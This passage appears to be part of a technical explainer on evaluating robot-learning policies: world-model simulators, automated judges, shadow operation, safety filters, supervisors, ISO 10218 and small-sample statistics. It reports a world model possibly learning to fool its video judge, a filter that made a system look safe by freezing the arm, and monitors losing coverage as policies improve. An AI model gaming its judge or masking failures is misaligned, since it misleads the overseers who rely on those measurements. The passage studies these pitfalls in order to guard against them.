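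The shares may also differ between policies. Suppose one bench policy succeeds 50% of the time and tends to miss by a few millimetres, so the world model turns 30% of its failures into successes. A second succeeds 55% of the time but misses by a wide margin, so the model turns only 5% of its failures into successes. With $m$ at 14% for both, the first would score 58% in the world model and the second about 50%, so the developer would choose the worse policy.

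### When another model judges the video

Relying on human judges limits how many tests a developer can run, so many researchers use a vision-language model to score the videos instead. General-purpose models are not yet reliable at this. In *GigaWorld-1*, one such model's ratings of the physical interaction between robot and object had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores.

The researchers got much better results by training a judge on human scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one point 99.2% of the time. The paper calls this "near-perfect agreement", but a score of 2 means that the simulated outcome was right and a score of 1 means that it was wrong, so the judge could be within one point and still mistake an invented success for a correct prediction. Agreement was 0.73 on a measure that corrects for chance and gives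 larger errors more weight, where 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues' judge looks for visible defects instead of deciding whether the task succeeded. On 4,893 held-out videos, it agreed with human labels 83% of the time on whether the interaction was plausible. They had also used the judge to train the world model, DreamTrue. The model might have learned to produce videos that passed the judge's check without becoming more accurate, so they relied on people for the final assessment. Even a perfect judge of the images would miss some errors, because the gripper can hide the point of contact from the cameras.

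An automated judge also makes a good overall result harder to interpret. HF-WM's correlation measures the world model and GPT-5 together. If the world model showed too many successes and GPT-5 were too strict, the two errors could cancel. Replacing either model with a better one might then make the estimates worse.

### How much a correlation over six policies supports

A correlation of 0.983 over six policies is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1. This interval assumes that the six are a random sample of the policies a developer might want to test, but all six came from one leaderboard.

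The correlation also depends on how far apart the policies are. If a simulator adds random error to otherwise correct success rates, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the real success rates and $\sigma_e$ is the typical size of the error. With a spread of 20 percentage points and a typical error of 4, the correlation is 0.98. If the same simulator compares policies with a spread of only 3 points, it falls to 0.6.

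HF-WM's average error of 2.4 percentage points needs similar care because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the policies' true success rates. With 90 sessions, a real success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points. The estimates could match the recorded results more closely than this because they used actions recorded in the same sessions. If a policy happened to do unusually well in those sessions, its recorded actions would carry that luck into the simulation. In a closed-loop test, the policy would have to choose its actions again, so the match would probably be less close.

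The Veo study better supports testing a policy before it has moved a robot, because its policies did act in the generated world. But its main comparison covers only eight versions of one policy, on one type of robot, in eight-second episodes. A more demanding test would use policies with similar success rates and record the simulator's predictions before the physical trials began.

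## What shadow operation shows and what it cannot

In shadow operation, the candidate policy receives real observations, but its proposed actions are not carried out. Shadow operation therefore cannot show the consequences of those actions, whereas a world model can predict them, though its predictions may be wrong. At the bench, the old scripted program would keep controlling the arm. For each decision, the software would log what both controllers proposed and how long the candidate took.

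Since an arm can move by any amount, the developer has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. A simple disagreement rate is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert a_t^{\text{cand}}-a_t^{\text{inc}}\rVert > \delta\big]$$

where $a_t^{\text{cand}}$ and $a_t^{\text{inc}}$ are the actions that the candidate and the incumbent propose at decision $t$, $N$ is the number of decisions, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A tolerance of 5 millimetres may produce many more disagreements than one of 20, so an agreement rate means little without it.

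### What the log can establish

A few weeks of shadow operation can show what the candidate proposes under live sensor conditions that a developer may never have recorded, such as afternoon glare, dropped frames or a smear of oil on the lens. The log also shows whether the candidate keeps up with live data, for example when the network is busy. A shadow test could have revealed that the 8-bit version of OpenVLA was slow, but not that it would succeed less often. If both controllers share a computer, the candidate may run faster once it has the machine to itself than it did in shadow operation.

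The developer can sometimes identify false alarms directly from the log. Suppose the candidate outputs an emergency stop command 30 times in a shift, and the cameras show that nobody was near the arm each time. All 30 were false alarms, and the developer doesn't need to know what would have happened if the arm had stopped. An alarm is harder to score when a worker's hand was close but moved away in time. Missed alarms are even harder to score, because the log contains few real emergencies.

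Shadow operation can also turn up situations that nobody thought to test. Pauly, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, described this use in cars in May 2019, when there were no technical standards for the method. Pauly warned that the logs usually contain personal data, which European law protects, and that a manufacturer has to process any safety-relevant data it receives. A company that films a worker at a bench would probably face similar duties, including a duty to review any alarming disagreements it logs.

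### Why the log cannot score a disagreement

Suppose the candidate proposes grasping a part from the right, but the scripted program controls the arm and moves to grasp it from the left. The next image shows the gripper on the left, so the candidate now proposes an action for a position its own actions wouldn't have led to. If that action matches the scripted program's, the log records agreement. Had the candidate been in control, the gripper would have been on the right, perhaps pushing the part against the wall of the bin, but the log contains no image of that.

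Suppose the log covers 10,000 decisions and the controllers agree on 99.5% of them, leaving 50 disagreements. The candidate's choice might have been better than the incumbent's in all 50, worse in all 50, or just as good. A person reviewing the log could easily reject some choices, such as driving the gripper into the table, but could only guess which of two plausible grasps on an oily part was better. The incumbent's success wouldn't show that its grasp was better, because the candidate's might have worked too.

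The 99.5% figure also sounds better than it is. If each pick takes 200 decisions, the log covers 50 picks, with an average of one disagreement per pick. If disagreements are independent, the share of picks without any is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 37\%$$

The candidate would have stayed close to the recorded path throughout about 18 of the 50 picks. In the other 32, it would at some point have done something whose result nobody saw. Real disagreements tend to cluster, since a candidate that prefers the right-hand grasp may keep proposing it for many frames in a row. The same 50 disagreements could therefore come from two picks, so developers should report how many picks contain a disagreement as well as how many decisions do.

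Agreement doesn't prove that the candidate is right, because both controllers may reach for the same reflection. If they do, the agreement still shows that the candidate would have made the same mistake.

### Situations that a good incumbent avoids

A competent incumbent also keeps the robot out of trouble, so shadow operation rarely tests the candidate in the situations where it most needs testing. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), a blog post about automated driving, describes this problem in data from human-driven cars, which has gaps because people avoid some situations that an automated system might get into. The post adds that such data may come mainly from fairly low-risk conditions and under-represent failures that are rare with a human operator present.

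At the bench, the scripted program might wedge a part in the corner of the bin once in 5,000 picks, while the learned policy would do so once in 20. Over 1,000 picks in shadow operation, with the scripted program in control, there is an 82% chance that the learned policy never sees a wedged part, but if it were in control for that many picks, it would have to deal with about 50. Extending the shadow test would add only one wedged part per 5,000 picks on average.

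The log also records how workers behave around the old controller, and those workers may behave quite differently around a new one. Someone who has spent a year beside the scripted program knows where the arm will go next and keeps clear of it.

This mismatch doesn't invalidate every measurement. Yang and colleagues tuned an arm's controller using recorded demonstrations, then repeated the calculation with data from five simulated rollouts of the policy per task. The two settings differed by at most 0.05, and success rates were about the same. The setting summarises effort and energy over many movements, so a few unusual states may have had little effect on it, but a collision rate could depend almost entirely on such states.

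### Simulating forward from a disagreement

The usual remedy is to copy the scene into a simulator at the moment of disagreement and run the candidate's action on the simulated arm to see what happens. A related approach in automated driving is called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. The doctoral thesis *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021) presents it as a response to doubts about the credibility of both road tests and simulation. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) uses the same framework to assess safety while the vehicle is in operation.

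Simulating forward brings back simulator error. The simulator also needs a starting state, which the camera can't fully provide when a part is buried under others. From the second step on, the candidate responds to simulated images, so the test gradually loses the realism that live data was meant to provide. If the simulator replays the worker's recorded movements, the simulated worker won't react when the arm goes somewhere new.

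Even a fairly accurate simulator can mislead when failures are uncommon. Suppose the candidate would have failed in 5 of the 50 disagreements, and the simulator predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. On average it flags 4.5 of the 5 real failures and 4.5 of the 45 harmless choices, so about half of the flagged cases are false alarms. The simulation is still useful because it cuts the cases worth investigating from 50 to about nine.

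Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, give an early example of simulating forward from the present moment. Their method tests a learned policy for merging onto a highway before letting it act. It copies the current traffic into several simulated worlds and, in each one, makes one nearby vehicle slow down, hold its speed or speed up. It then runs each world forward for one second with the learned policy driving. The predicted collision rate is

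$$P_C = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_{ij}$$

where $K$ is the number of nearby vehicles, $M$ is the number of behaviours tried for each, and $C_{ij}$ is 1 if the policy crashes when vehicle $j$ follows behaviour $i$, and 0 otherwise. With four vehicles and three behaviours there are 12 worlds, so a crash in one of them gives a rate of about 8%. If the rate is above a chosen threshold, a conventional controller drives instead. The learned policy then resembles a shadow candidate, because it acts only in simulation.

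On its own, the learned policy reached its goal in 32% of episodes and crashed in 48%. Hart and Knoll report that the check greatly reduced collisions while keeping the success rate high. When they raised the threshold, the learned policy drove more often, collisions increased and success fell.

But the "actual" traffic in this experiment was also simulated, in the same software, so the forward simulations started from exact positions and used the right vehicle dynamics. No robot on a real bench or road can count on either. The altered vehicles also ignored everything around them, whereas a real driver might brake. In addition, a one-second forecast can miss a choice that causes a crash three seconds later. The experiment shows that checking a bad policy with a good simulator can prevent many crashes, but it does not show how well the check would work with the errors in a real sensor log.

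### Tesla's customer cars

The best-known account of shadow operation comes from Tesla's letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report on their tests. In the letter for 2017, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla described a fleet of hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars. Features under development ran in the background "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compared them with its existing driver-assistance system and with what drivers did. Tesla said it could use billions of miles of driving data from the fleet. It reported no tests in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year.

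Tesla's letter for 2019, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, did report such a test, in which one car drove a 12.2-mile route around Palo Alto to record a demonstration. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla has since logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for six years in a row.

The regulator's count can be near zero while Tesla's is in the billions because a car in shadow mode is not driving autonomously under California law, since a person or the existing system controls it. Tesla's figure also shouldn't be read as miles driven with a complete self-driving candidate running, because in the letter for 2018, quoted by Electrek, Tesla used "shadow mode" both for running features in the background and for receiving data about particular road situations.

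Tesla says the method shows how features would perform in real conditions. This claim is reasonable for a feature that recognises lane markings, because the markings stay where they are whatever the feature does. It is much less convincing for a feature that steers. The log records where the software would have turned the wheel, but other drivers responded to where the car actually went. A large fleet can record many more unusual scenes than a test team, but driving more miles doesn't show what would have happened if the software had been steering.

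### Shadow tests of robot arms

Searches of research preprints found no documented shadow trial on a physical robot arm or mobile robot, though companies may run such tests without publishing them. One practical obstacle is that a person who sorts parts by hand gives no commands to an arm, whereas a car's driver uses the same steering wheel and pedals as the software. The camera also records a hand where the policy's input should show a gripper. Shadow operation at a bench therefore needs either an older program that can already do the job or a person steering the arm.

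In the closest published example, *Governed Capability Evolution* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep replacing a robot's skills with new versions. Their procedure checks each version's interface and permissions, tests it in an isolated sandbox, and then runs it in shadow beside the current version. A version that passes takes control under monitoring, and the system can restore the old one if something goes wrong. They compared this procedure with installing every new version immediately and with never upgrading. They planted faults in some of the new versions of the grasping, aligning and placing skills.

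| After six rounds of upgrades, average of 15 runs | Task success | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every new version | 72.9% | 60% |
| Staged checks, including shadow operation | 67.4% | 0% |

An unsafe activation occurs when a new version takes control and then leads to unsafe behaviour. The staged procedure had no unsafe activations, but its success rate was only about two percentage points higher than with no upgrades. The 5.5-point gap in success rate between the two upgrade methods could be due to chance ($p = 0.094$), but the difference in unsafe activations was statistically significant ($p = 0.003$).

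The shadow stage found 40% of the problems detected in testing before activation, and the sandbox found the other 60%. These percentages don't measure how many problems both stages missed. One type of problem that only the shadow stage caught was retrying too often. This result probably wouldn't carry over to a real arm, because a candidate that never moves the arm can't fail a grasp and try again.

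Qin and colleagues estimate that without the shadow stage, unsafe activations would have risen from 0% to 6.2%. They calculated this mainly from existing logs, using the shadow recordings to work out how each rejected version would have behaved if it had controlled the robot. This assumes the recordings can show the consequences of actions that were never carried out, which shadow operation does not observe. They report that rerunning the test on five seeds gave results within two percentage points, but elsewhere list independent reruns as future work.

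The whole study also ran in a physics simulator. The "live" images and delays in the shadow stage were simulated, so the study doesn't test the main advantage of shadow operation, which is its use of real sensors and timing. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of physical tests is a significant limitation. They also note that restoring an old version is easier in simulation, where the software can reset the scene instantly. A real arm might first have to let go of a part and back out of the bin. Even in simulation, restoring the old version worked only about 80% of the time.

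### When the candidate sometimes acts

Letting the candidate control the robot some of the time would reveal some of the missing outcomes. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, do this in a training method that they call "shadow mode". A learning agent works alongside a conventional controller, and in one version the software chooses between their actions at every step:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{agent}} & \text{if } Q(s_t,a_t^{\text{agent}}) > Q(s_t,a_t^{\text{conv}})\\ a_t^{\text{conv}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

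$Q$ is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in state $s_t$. The agent takes over wherever its action has the higher estimated reward, and its share of the decisions grows as it learns. Gassert and Althoff tested the method on a simulated point that has to reach a goal on a flat square, usually with an obstacle. The conventional controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way, so the agent has room to improve on it.

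This is a sensible way to train, but on a real robot it would not be shadow operation, because the agent's commands would reach the motors and its mistakes could break things or hurt someone. The estimate $Q$ can also be wrong, especially for untried actions, so the agent may take control in a situation it can't handle. If a developer used this method at the bench and the agent acted for six minutes of every hour, it would control a real arm for ten hours of a 100-hour test. Those ten hours would need the same limits on speed, force and access as any other hardware trial.

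## What limits on speed, force, space and people do to a hardware test

The first physical trials of a policy usually combine several limits. At the bench, the team might reduce the arm's speed and force, replace the metal parts with foam blocks, put up a fence, and run the arm for only twenty minutes at a time. A supervisor would have a stop button, and a program between the policy and the motors might block commands that break a safety rule.

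Each limit makes some kind of harm less likely or less severe, but it also removes part of real use from the test.

| Limit | Harm it reduces | What the trial no longer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Hard impacts, and accidents that develop faster than a person can react | Delays, momentum and slipping at working speed |
| Reduced force | Crushed or trapped fingers, broken parts | Tight insertions, heavy loads, stuck parts |
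| Fenced workspace | Contact between the arm and people outside the fence | Hands in the bin, objects that people move |
| Soft or light objects | Injury and damage from dropped or thrown parts | The weight, stiffness and friction of real parts |
| No bystanders | Injury to people who aren't watching the arm | How people behave near the arm, and how the policy responds |
| Short sessions | Accidents caused by tired supervisors or overheating | Heat, wear, and errors that build up over a long task |
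| Supervisor with a stop button | Harm that develops slowly enough for a person to prevent | What the arm would have done next |
| Software that blocks unsafe commands | Movements that break a rule the software can check | The results of the blocked commands |

A foam block is light and soft, so even a poor grasp may hold it, whereas heavier objects needed more friction in Kim's simulated tests. Short sessions can miss errors whose effects appear later. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early mistake may stay hidden until the robot touches something much later. At the bench, a crooked part may cause no trouble until the tray is nearly full and the next part has to fit beside it.

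### Speed, energy and stopping distance

The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Here $v$ is the arm's speed and $m$ is its effective mass, meaning the mass it presents to anything it hits. An arm with an effective mass of 8 kg has 4 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s. At 0.25 m/s it has 0.25 joules, one sixteenth as much.

The force of an impact falls less steeply. If the arm hits a body part that behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, and all the energy goes into compressing it, the peak force is

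$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

A quarter of the speed therefore gives a quarter of the force. Low speed also does little to protect a hand trapped between the gripper and the bin wall, because the motors can keep pushing after the arm stops. To prevent that injury, the developer also needs a force limit.

Lower speed also gives the supervisor more time. The arm's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

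where $t$ is the time before braking starts and $b$ is the deceleration. If the supervisor takes half a second to press the button and the arm then slows at 5 m/s², it travels 60 cm from a speed of 1 m/s, but only 13 cm from 0.25 m/s. On a small bench, that can decide whether the supervisor can prevent a collision at all.

### Why success at low speed may not carry over

Slowing the arm also changes the task. Suppose the policy takes 100 milliseconds to turn a camera image into an action. In that time the gripper moves 2.5 cm at 0.25 m/s and 10 cm at 1 m/s. A delay that hardly matters in the slow trial could make the arm overshoot the part at full speed.

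Slippage depends on speed too. If the arm follows the same path in four times the time, its accelerations fall to one sixteenth. To lift a part of mass $m$ with an upward acceleration $a$, the friction between the fingers and the part has to supply a force of

$$F = m(g+a)$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². Suppose the part weighs 0.2 kg, and the arm accelerates upwards at 8 m/s² at full speed and 0.5 m/s² at quarter speed. The grip needs to supply 3.6 newtons at full speed but only 2.1 in the slow trial. An oily grip that can supply 3 newtons would hold the part every time in the slow trial and drop it at full speed.

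Low speed can also cause failures. If the policy learned from demonstrations at normal speed and the controller caps the arm's speed, each new image shows the arm further behind its position in the demonstrations. Some movements, such as shaking a wedged part loose, need momentum. The slow 8-bit version of OpenVLA suggests that timing alone can matter a good deal.

A slow trial is much better evidence about things that depend little on speed, such as whether the policy picks the right part and whether the cameras are properly calibrated.

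### Counting the supervisor's rescues

A stop button protects people during a trial, but it can make the results look better than they are. Suppose a robot arm attempts 50 picks. It completes 44, drops the part in 2, and heads for the wall of the bin in the other 4, so the supervisor stops it. If the team leaves out the interrupted picks, the success rate is 44 out of 46, or 96%. If the supervisor moves the arm clear, lets it finish, and counts those picks as successes, the rate is 48 out of 50, which is also 96%. Without help, the arm completed 44 out of 50, or 88%.

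The four stops are also some of the trial's best evidence about safety. The team should count each one as an event and record the arm's position, its speed and the supervisor's reason for stopping it.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, offer a useful way to classify such events. They studied a safety monitor, a program that brakes a simulated self-driving car when it detects danger. They first ran every trip without the monitor, so they could distinguish crashes it prevented, crashes it failed to prevent, false alarms, and periods when it correctly did nothing.

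A bench team can use the same categories for a human supervisor, but often can't be sure that a stop was necessary, because nobody sees what the arm would have done without it. Shadow operation has the same problem when two controllers disagree. Counting doubtful stops as necessary is the cautious choice.

### A safety filter that stopped the arm

Software that blocks unsafe commands can distort a trial even more than a supervisor can, because it may act many times a second without anybody noticing. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from its own system.

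The experimenters ran six simulated manipulation tasks with the filter on and off, for 50 episodes in each condition. They inserted commands that moved the arm too fast, drove it towards the edge of its workspace or pressed down too hard. On the five single-arm tasks, the filter removed 98% to 100% of the safety violations. But it did so mostly by replacing the whole command with zeros on about 98% to 100% of steps, so the arm barely moved.

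The developers had put a keep-out zone where the arm needed to work. The zone extended 5 cm either side of the centre of the simulated world, and the software added a margin of 8 cm on each side, making a box 26 cm across. The original software also never passed the arm's position to the filter, which used a default position inside the box and so blocked every command. When Qin and colleagues supplied the real position, the filter still blocked most commands because the box covered space the arm had to use.

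No task succeeded with the filter on, but this is weak evidence of the fault because only one task succeeded without it, in one episode out of 50 (2%). Four of the tasks used untrained policies. The share of discarded commands is much clearer evidence. The one task that succeeded without the filter used two arms, and the filter removed only 35% of its violations, largely because it tracked just the first arm.

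The original test recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time but not task success, so a filter that freezes the arm looks nearly perfect. Qin and colleagues describe two checks that would have caught the faults. One checks that the filter allows a movement known to be safe, and the other checks that the position the filter receives matches the one the robot reports.

A filter that works properly can still hide a fault in the policy. If the bench policy repeatedly commands the gripper into the table and the filter trims each command, no contact occurs during the trial and the policy appears safe. The team should therefore log both the policy's commands and the arm's movements, and report how often they differed.

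### A better policy can weaken its monitor

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether it is safe to measure a monitor once and then keep it while the policy improves. They used five versions of a neural network saved during training, and each version drove the simulated car through 2,400 scenarios. The monitor was a conventional program that detected obstacles from laser measurements.

They measured the monitor's coverage $c$, the share of crashes it prevented. If the controller on its own would crash $r$ times per kilometre, the rate with the monitor is

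$$r_{\text{with monitor}} = r(1-c)$$

The clearest result came from scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Controller | Crashes per km alone | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Further training had removed many of the mistakes the monitor could correct, and a larger share of the remaining ones were mistakes it could not correct. Across all four traffic conditions, assuming that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%.

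These cars were far worse than anything a company would put on a road, and the monitor braked only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so it couldn't cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can happen but doesn't show how common it is. They recommend testing the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. So for the bench arm, a filter's record with last month's policy would be weak evidence of how well it protects people from this month's policy.

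### The 2018 Uber crash

Human supervisors can also become less effective as a system improves, because they have less to do. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 blog post, suggests that there may be a "valley of danger" in which a self-driving car is good enough to make its safety driver complacent but still needs one.

Suppose the bench policy makes a dangerous movement once in 100 picks, and an alert supervisor misses one in 50 of these movements. The supervisor then misses one dangerous movement in every 5,000 picks. If a better policy makes such a movement only once in 1,000 picks, but a bored supervisor misses one in four, the rate of missed dangerous movements rises to one in every 4,000 picks.

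On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with one safety driver supervising. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the driver had failed to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone.

The investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The board also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and oversaw its safety drivers.

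Uber had previously put two people in each test car. According to the blog post, a second person can watch the road while the driver takes a break of a few seconds, and makes the work less monotonous. Besides the driver's inattention, the crash involved software that left emergencies to the driver and a separate braking system that was off. A bench team would create a similar weakness if it disabled the arm's built-in collision stop because the stop kept interrupting the policy, and then relied on one supervisor.

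### What ISO 10218:2025 requires and leaves open

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers many of these limits. New editions of both parts came out in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as a partly completed machine, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the safeguards around them.

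The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, including laboratories and warehouses, so it could apply to the bench. It excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can reach, and Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Many home robots would therefore fall outside it.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, summarises some of the main requirements. An application must have an emergency stop, a protective stop that devices such as light curtains can trigger, and a reduced-speed function that keeps the arm at or below 250 mm/s, the speed used in the example above.

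Each safety function also has a default performance level, from a to e, that sets how reliably it must work. The default is c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop and reduced speed. A designer can choose a different level after a more detailed risk assessment. Very weak robots form a separate class with lower requirements.

Part 2 also covers work without a fence. One method slows or stops the arm as a person approaches, and another limits its power and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The contact limits differ between a trapped body part and one that the arm pushes aside. ISO states that only an application, not a robot by itself, can qualify as collaborative. An arm that is harmless while holding a foam block could still cut someone while holding sharp metal.

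According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers who follow the standard have been able to presume since 7 September 2026 that they meet the safety requirements it covers in the EU's Machinery Directive.

None of the clause headings in either part of ISO 10218 mentions machine learning. This is partly a strength, because a speed limit or protective stop works the same way whatever program controls the arm. But these functions can work correctly while the policy drops every part, so meeting the standard is little evidence of how well the policy performs. Kim also notes that the standard gives limited guidance on validating learned policies.

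ISO's definition of a robot application includes the workpieces and the task program, so installing a new policy or replacing foam with steel arguably changes the application and calls for a new assessment. Retraining makes assessment harder because a developer might retrain a policy every week, while a factory may leave a conventional program unchanged for years.

### Widening one limit at a time

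Before relaxing any limit, the team should write down the task performance and safety the arm must achieve under the current limits. The requirements in Kim's simulated tests could serve as a model. At least 92% of grasps must succeed, the arm may drop no more than 3% of objects, and there must be no collisions. Compared with a baseline, the arm may take no more than 10% longer and miss no more than 1.2 times as many grasps. A filter that froze the arm would cause no collisions but would fail the success and time requirements. A bench team would need its own thresholds, and the number of picks needed at each step depends on how rare a failure the team wants to detect.

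The team should then change only one limit. If it raises the speed and replaces foam with metal on the same day, it won't know which change caused any new drops. It makes sense to plan speed increases by energy. Going from 0.25 to 0.35, 0.5, 0.71 and 1 m/s roughly doubles the energy at each step, whereas jumping from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s quadruples it.

Changing limits separately can miss failures that occur only when two limits change at once, so the team also has to test combinations. Suppose the team tightens the oily grip from the earlier example until the grip can supply 5 newtons. The arm can now lift a 0.2 kg part at full speed, which takes 3.6 newtons, and a 0.4 kg part at quarter speed, which takes 4.1 newtons. But lifting the heavier part at full speed takes 7.1 newtons, so the arm would drop it despite passing both separate tests.

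After a necessary or doubtful stop, the team should return to the previous limits until it understands the cause. It should return to the tightest limits whenever it installs a new version of the policy, and check that version before loosening them. Qin and colleagues compared two ways of catching bad versions in simulation. The first tested each new version against the current one before installing it. It rejected all 12 deliberately damaged versions, but also 22.5% of the undamaged ones. The damage was large enough to make catching all 12 nearly certain. The second method installed every version and restored the old one if performance fell by more than 15%. It caught only 9 of the 12 and missed all three damaged versions in one of the four runs, and on a real arm each miss would leave a worse policy in control.

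The team should test the arm around people last. When the fence is opened, the team should return to 0.25 m/s and light parts, even if the arm has already passed at full speed with metal ones, because nobody was inside the fence during the earlier trials. The first person inside could be a colleague who knows how the arm moves and has their own stop button. A distracted worker is a harder test and should be a separate step.

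## What a few dozen hardware trials can show, and what simulation can add

Before a team relaxes a limit, it must decide whether the arm has done well enough under the current one, often from only a few dozen trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of physical trials in published studies at 20 to 40.

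### The uncertainty in a success rate

Suppose the bench arm gets the part into the tray in 27 of 30 attempts. The measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate, meaning the share of successes over an endless run of similar attempts, could be higher or lower. The standard error formula that Jang applied to thousands of trials gives a 95% interval of 79% to 101% here, and no arm can succeed 101% of the time. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

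$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 27 successes in 30, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Kim's simulated tests required at least 92% of grasps to succeed. From 27 successes in 30 trials, the bench team couldn't tell whether its arm met a similar requirement or fell well short of it.

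When the success rate is between 25% and 75% and there are at least 36 trials, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) approximates the 95% margin more simply as $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 17 percentage points for 36 trials, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

### No failures in 30 trials

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the arm's true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect record 5% of the time:

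$$(1-f)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1-0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

An arm that fails almost once in ten attempts could get through 30 trials without a failure. Even 30 straight successes wouldn't quite establish a 92% success rate, which would take 36.

There is a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $f$ is small, $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$, so

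$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A few dozen trials therefore provide almost no evidence about rare severe harm. At two minutes per trial, 3,000 trials would take 100 hours. These limits apply only if no trial fails, and a single failure in 30 trials raises the limit from about 10% to about 15%.

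These calculations assume that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions the claim covers, which isn't true of 30 attempts with the same part. They also assume that those conditions stay the same. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed all eight new trials, which used the same starting arrangements as before. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400, so something in the surroundings had probably changed. The Wilson interval for the first 20 trials, 43% to 82%, accounts only for chance variation under unchanged conditions.

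### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know which of two policies is better, and this takes more trials than measuring one policy because both success rates are uncertain. If the policies succeed at rates $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ in $n$ trials each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)+\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}}$$

Suppose the old bench policy succeeds in 24 of 30 trials and the new one in 27. The new policy is ahead by 10 points, but the 95% margin of error is about ±18 points, so it could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 28 points better.

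How a team runs its trials can also make two equally good policies look different. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies that succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If by chance one policy had been tested mainly on easy arrangements and the other mainly on hard ones, the first would have looked much better.

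They recommend testing both policies from the same starting arrangements, in the same session and in mixed order, so that changes in lighting or wear on the robot affect both. The person scoring the trials should not know which policy is running. The scorer should also not have recorded the demonstrations, because demonstrators know how to lay out a scene so that the robot does well. Yakefu and colleagues saw this when developers tested their own models.

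Somebody should write down what counts as success before the trials begin. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. With 30 trials per policy, a few such judgements could decide which policy comes out ahead. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may also favour it without meaning to.

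### Stopping early without more false results

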